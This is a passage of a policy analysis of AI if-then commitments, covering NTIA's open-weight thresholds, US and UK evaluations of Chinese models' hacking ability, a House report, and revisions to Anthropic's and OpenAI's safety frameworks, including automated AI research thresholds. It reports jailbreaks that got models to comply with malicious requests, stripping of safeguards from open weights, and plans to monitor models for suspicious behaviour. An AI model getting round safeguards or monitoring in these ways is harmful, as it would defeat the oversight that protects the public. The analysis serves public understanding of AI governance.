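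The link between thresholds and responses is the weak point. When an indicator reaches its threshold, the government only "should consider" intervening. NTIA wanted it to intervene only where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, and to restrict models only if there was also "significant evidence of risk". Reaching a threshold would therefore start a discussion without guaranteeing a response. The delta smelt plan similarly guaranteed a meeting of biologists but no change to the pumps.

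### The decision matrix

In the report's appendix, NTIA works through one example, in which a model helps someone inside the United States make a weapon. Evaluators would ask how much training a person needs to succeed with the model's help and how hard the materials are to get. The two answers correspond to a cell in a grid, which lists what the government might restrict.

| Where people get the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
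|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
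| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting the weights of certain open models and access to certain closed ones. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who retrain a closed model through its developer's servers. These controls would not affect open weights.

Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cells. It is the only option in two, where the law already controls the materials tightly but people without advanced training can succeed with the model's help. With the grid, officials would have a reason to act when a model let graduates do what used to take a doctorate, and they would have to consider controls on sales before assuming that weights should be banned.

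NTIA presented the template as an illustration of how decisions might work and said that it was not suggesting specific thresholds or measures. The responsible agency "may or may not decide to recommend" the options in a cell of the grid. NTIA left the real risk cases to subject experts and advised deferring to agencies that already monitored such risks, but the template does not assign its own example risk to any of them. It also does not specify how reliably the person must succeed, who makes the final judgement, or how soon the agency must decide.

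### The policymaking runway

NTIA's most useful idea was the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability first appearing in a leading closed model and in an open-weight one. Restrictions work best before that period ends. A trigger based on closed models' scores, like the one in the first invented clause, is therefore useful only if officials can bring the rule into force in time.

The organisations that answered NTIA's request for comments disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, calculated that open models had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only 8 to 10 months to match GPT-3.5. Meta thought a general estimate was impossible.

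The UK government's AI Security Institute has since measured how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model 70 short cyber tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, then looked for the closed model with the most similar results. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the network attack. The institute gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer tests.

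The newest estimate is from Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry finds that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

A government decision usually takes longer than that. NTIA took nine months after the executive order to recommend waiting. The House inquiry into Chinese open-weight models, described below, took almost seven months to produce nonbinding recommendations. The table uses the 12-month decision lag from the earlier examples, which is optimistic for a government that would first have to settle its legal authority.

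| Estimate of the runway | Length | When a rule that takes 12 months would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | About 18 months | 6 months early |
| Unlearn.AI, 2024 | 6 to 12 months | Between just in time and 6 months late |
| UK institute, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | 2 to 6 months late |
| UK institute, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | 5 to 8 months late |
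| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | 5 to 6 months late |

Officials who wait for a closed model to reach the dangerous level will therefore be too late, so they need a buffer. The runway gives them some extra time, which should be subtracted from the decision lag in the earlier formula. The trigger for closed models then equals the level of concern divided by 2 to the power of ((decision lag − runway) / doubling time). With a 12-month lag, a 6.5-month runway and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger is about 35 percent of the level of concern. If officials are worried about open models that can do 160-hour software tasks, they should start work when closed models reach about 55 hours. The best public models were at up to 27 hours in November 2026, so closed models would reach that trigger in a little under four months if the trend holds. This assumes that the lag on software tasks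 is similar to the lag on hacking.

The government could also shorten its decision lag by using export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026. In 2024, NTIA had mentioned export law as a possible basis for restricting weights. A similar order might stop an American developer from publishing a model, if officials knew about the release beforehand. It would not bind developers in China, and by 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese.

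### What the government did after July 2024

In the 28 months after NTIA's report, no federal agency appears to have published a risk portfolio for open-weight models or a threshold for any indicator. There also seems to be no public list of criteria for deciding which models need a test before release. The secret testing framework of August 2026 may contain a cyber threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether it covers open weights.

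In practice, policy moved towards NTIA's third option. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export rules that covered the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published ones. The next administration revoked the order that had commissioned NTIA's report, then withdrew the export rules in May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for open models and left the decision about releasing weights to developers. It also assigned NTIA to help persuade small businesses to adopt open models. The plan assigned CAISI, the US testing centre, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so some monitoring continued, but without any rule for acting on the results.

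CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models, one of them jointly with the UK institute.

| Model and developer | Release of the weights | Published findings | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and V3.1, DeepSeek | January and August 2025 | September 2025 | Behind US models, with weaker safeguards |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | November 2025 | After release | Best Chinese model so far, behind US models |
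| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | July 2026 | Probably the best open-weight model; six months behind overall, four on hacking |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Planned for 27 July 2026 at the latest | 23 July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Planned for about 28 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Best open-weight model yet at hacking |

The DeepSeek evaluation found that one version of R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the US models. Two months later, NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

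CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most requests with an obviously malicious purpose but none of ten tasks that involved building a working cyberattack. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's permission. The assessment is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, which suggests CAISI published it at least a month after the weights came out. Governments can easily test open weights, but everyone else can download them as soon as officials can.

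Kimi K3 was an exception, because Moonshot offered it through its servers before publishing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing them. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never used them to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of attack, whereas the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41. The UK and US governments therefore had evidence while the weights were still private, but they had no published threshold to compare it with and no authority over Moonshot's release.

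Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai voluntarily planned to hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. If Z.ai kept to that plan, CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights came out. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that simple techniques got past the controls in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

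Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's own Mythos Preview from five months earlier, could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI independently ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. Barry's estimate is somewhat more reassuring because it compares GLM-5.3 to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which predate Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate and Fasano and colleagues' finding could both be right if GLM-5.3 is better at building attacks than at cyber tasks in general.

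Officials could not fill in NTIA's grid with any of this evidence. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, but it did not check whether the answers were accurate. The test therefore can't show whether a person with a bachelor's degree could now make a weapon. CAISI also left the model's built-in refusals switched on, although anyone with the weights can remove them. NTIA and CAISI were both part of the Commerce Department, but CAISI's 2026 tests did not measure what NTIA's 2024 template required.

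### The November 2026 House report

Congress returned to open-weight models without waiting for a threshold. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China responded to DeepSeek by suggesting that federal agencies and contractors be banned from buying Chinese AI models, as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* reported. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the model had packed "a year's worth of unresolved AI policy debate" into one news cycle.

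By then the Republican chairs of that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee had begun a joint investigation. It began on 29 April, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which mentions growing concern that Chinese companies were extracting capabilities from US models. The chairs published their findings on 20 November. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also examined whether US strategy was forcing companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

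Much of their case concerns American companies' dependence on Chinese models. The foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company pays the developers. The chairs accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

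The chairs also argue that the models are becoming dangerous in themselves. They warn that people can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and that nobody can still assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. They cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An official portfolio would have tracked this kind of incident, although a single case does not show how much more the attacker could do with the model than without it.

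The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where companies get their models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, which is close to what NTIA had called step one.

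The chairs do not appear to have used NTIA's framework. Their foreword mentions company documents, classified briefings, roundtables and a September 2026 advisory from three security agencies, but not the 2024 report. They base their argument on what happened with Huawei and the Chinese drone maker DJI. They do not claim that any indicator has passed a threshold, though no agency had given them one to use.

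NTIA asked whether anyone should publish the weights of a dangerous model, whereas the chairs are mostly concerned with whose models American companies use. Their focus is reasonable if the danger is dependence on China. But people could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model just as easily, so the chairs' cyber argument counts against publishing an American equivalent of GLM-5.3. If Congress funds an open-weight initiative, someone will have to decide how capable its models may be, and NTIA's unfinished thresholds would help.

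### Scoring the seven parts

The scores cover both what NTIA wrote and what the government had done by December 2026. Each part scores 2 if complete, 1 if partial and 0 if missing.

| Part | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 | NTIA described good indicators, and CAISI has measured hacking skill and the lag behind closed models. No agency has published an official list. |
| Threshold | 0 | NTIA disclaimed the values in its template, and no agency appears to have published others. |
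| Monitor | 1 | CAISI tests leading Chinese models, but mostly after release. NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. |
| Response | 1 | NTIA listed specific options, but none falls due at any point. |
| Actor with authority | 0 | NTIA did not name a decision-maker or examine questions of legal authority in detail. |
| Deadline | 0 | NTIA set no date for the portfolios, a review or a response. |
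| Written record | 2 | NTIA published its reasons, the arguments against each option, and extensive notes on the comments. |

The policy scores 5 out of 14, but this total overstates how good the policy is, because a strong part can't make up for a missing one. When CAISI found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than any previous open-weight model, nobody was required to decide whether that level of ability was too high.

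NTIA deserves only part of the blame. As an advisory agency, it had no power to make other departments choose thresholds or to give CAISI a budget. The Biden administration had six months to act on the report, and the Trump administration has had almost two years but has preferred to encourage open models. The Trump administration was entitled to change the policy, but it could have announced that it was dropping the promise to monitor against thresholds and explained why.

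### The case that not restricting was right

The decision may have been right even if the policy behind it was badly designed. The best argument for it is that an American restriction in 2024 would have applied to companies such as Meta, while the open-weight models that worry Congress in 2026 come from China. NTIA had warned that the risks would persist if other countries did not restrict their own models. The House chairs complain that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative, and a restriction would probably have made that worse. They also find that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To the extent that Chinese developers did this by collecting answers from closed models, a rule about open weights would not have stopped them.

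The danger also took time to develop. In July 2026, two years after NTIA's report, Kimi K3 still could not complete the most serious kind of browser attack on any of the 41 flaws. A restriction imposed in 2024 would have limited the considerable benefits of open models for two years before any of them came close to the best closed models of April 2026. The UK institute notes that users can run open models privately and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights. Open models are also cheap. A long run of the simulated network attack cost the institute about $85 with either of two closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

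Some restrictions could have applied to foreign models. NTIA suggested requiring hosting platforms to remove restricted weights, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from one such platform, Hugging Face, a US company. Removing the weights would keep the models away from law-abiding businesses but not from a determined attacker, because people can share copies through file-sharing networks, as NTIA pointed out. It would therefore reduce dependence on foreign models more than it would reduce hacking.

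Defenders can make better use of the lead time. Organisations in Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fixing a flaw stops attackers from using it, whether their model is American or Chinese, open or closed. This response fits NTIA's view that the best remedies often do not involve the weights.

These arguments are convincing for 2024 and 2025, and they are still strong against a purely American ban. They are a much weaker excuse for the missing thresholds, because fixing software and keeping risky models out of power stations also take months, and someone has to decide when to start. If the government had set a threshold for hacking by closed models, Mythos Preview could have triggered it in April 2026, giving agencies more than four months to secure public systems before Z.ai's planned release of GLM-5.3.

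## How company if-then commitments have held up

Laws that enforce a company's own if-then commitments are only as strong as the commitments. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and several models have since come close enough to a threshold to test how companies respond. Companies have usually added protections, but they have been much less willing to promise to stop, and in 2026 Anthropic withdrew the clearest such promise.

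### What companies promised in Seoul

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protections, and explain how the company would tell whether a model had reached them. A company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds promised not to develop or deploy the model, and the commitments made no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead.

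Ten of the sixteen companies that signed commitments in Seoul were among the twelve whose frameworks METR compared in 2025. The other two frameworks came from Magic and Nvidia. The signatories missing from the comparison included IBM, Samsung, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later released GLM-5.3.

Even when companies published frameworks, compliance was hard to judge because most of the thresholds were too vague to test. The Seoul commitments also didn't say who would decide whether a company had complied. In August 2025, *Time* magazine reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its pledge, because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish detailed safety information until weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and neither side could prove its case from the Seoul text.

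### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest history of any framework, and the company has published every version. The 2023 original sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections, loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could build the protections, until it caught up.

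The 2023 policy had a narrow escape clause that let Anthropic loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival with weaker protections would not have qualified as an emergency.

The October 2024 version widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it lowered them, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

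The same version loosened the trigger. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the original policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. The 2024 version replaced this with informal estimates because Anthropic thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to run tests often instead of improving them. Under the 2024 version, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger protections.

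Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and most of the reasons are good. A company should raise its threshold if it discovers that the threshold is well below the dangerous level. But all the changes left more to the judgement of the company's own staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) also allowed interim measures when the required safeguards were not ready, which made a pause one option among several.

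### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

The policy worked best on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it called ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not established that the model could do this, but it treated the uncertainty as sufficient reason to act, accepting both the burden of proof and the downsides of the protections.

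The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges, and tighter security for the model's weights. Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, or against employees working under pressure from a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights. This argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it some months earlier.

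The response was also incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. Contractors presumably pose less risk than anonymous members of the public, but they still had access to a model that Anthropic had decided not to offer without safeguards. An auditor checking in 2025 would have found that the trigger had fired and that the response had followed, but the second finding would have been only partly correct.

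### Why version 3.0 dropped the pause

Until February 2026, the opening lines of Anthropic's policy described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the unconditional commitment. The policy now has one list of measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do, and another of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

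The main reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one stops to build protections while the rest carry on, the least careful companies determine how fast development goes. The company that stopped also loses its ability to study the most advanced models and its influence over policy. This argument against pausing alone is serious if rivals are close behind and nobody else would copy the pause. It is weaker if a pause by a leading company would move governments to act, or if much of the rivals' progress comes from imitating the leader.

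An unconditional pause also gives the company a motive to avoid triggering it. The people who interpret the tests know that a finding of danger could stop the work of everyone around them, and when results are ambiguous, they can usually find a respectable reason to wait for another test. If the finding leads only to more disclosure and security work, it is easier for them to be frank, but the finding then obliges the company to do less.

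A conditional pause survives in an appendix to the policy, which sets out three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a model past the research threshold described below, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
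| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of the three cases covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries most people. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision as open as it would be without a policy.

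Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic or press for a law might well have chosen differently without the promise to pause. Karnofsky, defending the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He also concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

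Anthropic did give warning, and its 2024 text included an exception for careless rivals. But the headline promise to pause was unconditional, and competition from less cautious developers was the most predictable obstacle to keeping it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The timing of the change looks odd because Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Giving up the promise in advance was more honest than waiting for a threshold and then ignoring it, and it gave governments notice that they could not rely on a voluntary pause. It also means that no new evidence about danger forced the change.

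In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall judgement on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grade itself against them. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind after reading the August one. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming, such as the classifier gap.

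### The threshold for automated AI research

The most important test of the new policy concerns its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models can do much of the work of building their successors, every other dangerous capability may arrive sooner than expected. Anthropic has redefined this threshold several times.

| Version | What the policy did about AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Set no threshold for it |
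| 2.0, October 2024 | Added one: a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, or "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the two tests into separate levels with separate safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Stopped promising to meet the matching safeguards regardless of what rivals do |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Revised how Anthropic would judge whether a model had reached it |
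| 3.4, July 2026 | Set the current test of doubled progress and ruled out cases where progress is steady or slowing |

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling due only to hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

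Progress doubles when two years' worth happens in one. The policy's example starts with a year in which training compute triples and better algorithms triple what each unit of compute achieves, so effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). Two such years would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). A company whose effective compute had been growing ninefold a year would therefore meet the test if it grew about 81-fold in one year, not the 18-fold that comes from doubling nine.

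AI has to speed up research a great deal to produce that result. If compute still only triples, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that gives equal weight to research labour and the computing power needed to test ideas. In this model, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she arrives at a factor of about ten, though she stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. A company whose researchers were working three or four times as fast could therefore still be well short of the threshold.

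The July test may nevertheless be easier to meet than the 2024 one. The 2024 test measured acceleration against the average pace between 2018 and 2024, which Anthropic put at roughly 35-fold a year, so fitting two years of progress into one meant about a thousandfold growth. At the ninefold annual pace in the newer example, that growth would take a little over three years. The ninefold figure is only an illustration, but if it is roughly right, the old definition required the pace of progress to about triple.

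The July revision narrowed the test in another way. Suppose that a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research made up the whole loss. AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the overall pace would not have changed, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It reasons that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process. This definition is defensible, but the threshold would give no warning until the shortage ended, when progress could jump. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

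### The August Risk Report and METR's review

METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

The second Risk Report, published on 14 August, described the situation as of 15 July, a week after the revised definition took effect. It rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. The judgement therefore depended on estimates of how fast the company was progressing.

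The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and left out the doubt expressed in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just under the threshold of two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

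METR read both the private and public versions of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. It calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the speed-up. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

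The measurement is too rough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to have practical meaning. METR's wider assessment, published the same day, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's baseline also contained a slow stretch for Anthropic, which may make the later pace look faster by comparison, whereas the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained period.

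METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, though the figure is close to the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra calculated separately. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded that the threshold had already been crossed.

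The terms of METR's access affect how far readers can rely on its review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it checked the company's measurements rather than making its own.

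Anthropic also used its right to redact the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended it as a way to avoid speeding up other laboratories. That is a commercial reason, but also a respectable one if the review concerns a dangerous acceleration. METR complained that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

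Formal rights were a poor guide to how much the public learned. For an October review of a different section of the same Risk Report, Anthropic could redact any passage or veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that the company redacted nothing. However, they had worked only from the internal report and had seen much less sensitive material.

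### The threshold in a share prospectus

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law requires a prospectus to describe the business's material risks. Investors can sue over misleading statements, which gives a company a stronger reason to be careful than a voluntary policy does.

The wording of the filing changed twice in fifteen days. In the first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. In the amendment of 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened. It also said it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), but it had not designated any current model as past the threshold.

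The second amendment, on 10 November, removed the sentence about current models. Anthropic now said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Two days later, Zinner, who compared the three filings, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

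The day before that filing, Anthropic had published the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had tested an early version in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Both statements are consistent with the filing, because the threshold can be met by a company's pace as well as by a single model, and the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects.

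Counting expected progress is good design because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has finished. Anthropic concedes in the filing that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators", so a trigger that can fire on a forecast provides a buffer. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment, and the filing does not specify which models it expects to speed up its research, by how much, or when. A sceptic might add that a company selling shares can benefit from announcing that its technology is about to accelerate, though that motive less easily explains Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration.

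The determination came nearly four months after 15 July, when the threshold had plausibly been crossed. At the pace METR reports, time horizons would have roughly doubled in that time.

### What the policy required next

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Version 3.4 lists what the company itself plans to do at this level:

- carry out ambitious "moonshot" research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
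- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings
- make its internal testers better at getting past its safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programme together
- publish Risk Reports on this work, with review by at least one credible outside party

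Some of this was under way long before the determination, since Anthropic had recorded the launch of the moonshot projects in April. None of the items has a deadline counted from the day the company meets the threshold.

The recommendations for the whole industry are far more demanding. A developer at this level should be able to make a strong case that neither a team backed by a leading state nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic would have had to meet its own safeguards for the threshold or hold back. It now aims to meet the industry-wide standards but does not promise to.

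Two other provisions might have had more force. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has said that the company has met this threshold but not that any existing model has, so it is unclear whether the requirement has taken effect. The first situation in the appendix, where Anthropic is in the lead, applies to a model that it "will imminently develop". This provision could therefore already require a delay, but only if clear evidence showed that no competitor would soon have such a model.

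The next Risk Report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. In the filing, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" of the determination and would publish more. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes a translated passage of the 2 November filing, which says Anthropic did not intend to let Claude design new frontier models without effective human supervision, even if that became technically possible. Anthropic was considering a change to the policy to keep people in control of development. Such a rule could be the first firm limit at this threshold, but Anthropic would have written it after the trigger was met, which if-then commitments are supposed to prevent.

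### OpenAI's levels and its pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each danger. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI lacked definite proof that the model would help a novice make such weapons, but added the safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI began treating a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for hacking in February 2026, and did the same with GPT-5.5 in April.

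At the High level, OpenAI has responded much as it promised. Like Anthropic, it has an exception based on what rivals do. Its April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the decision, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

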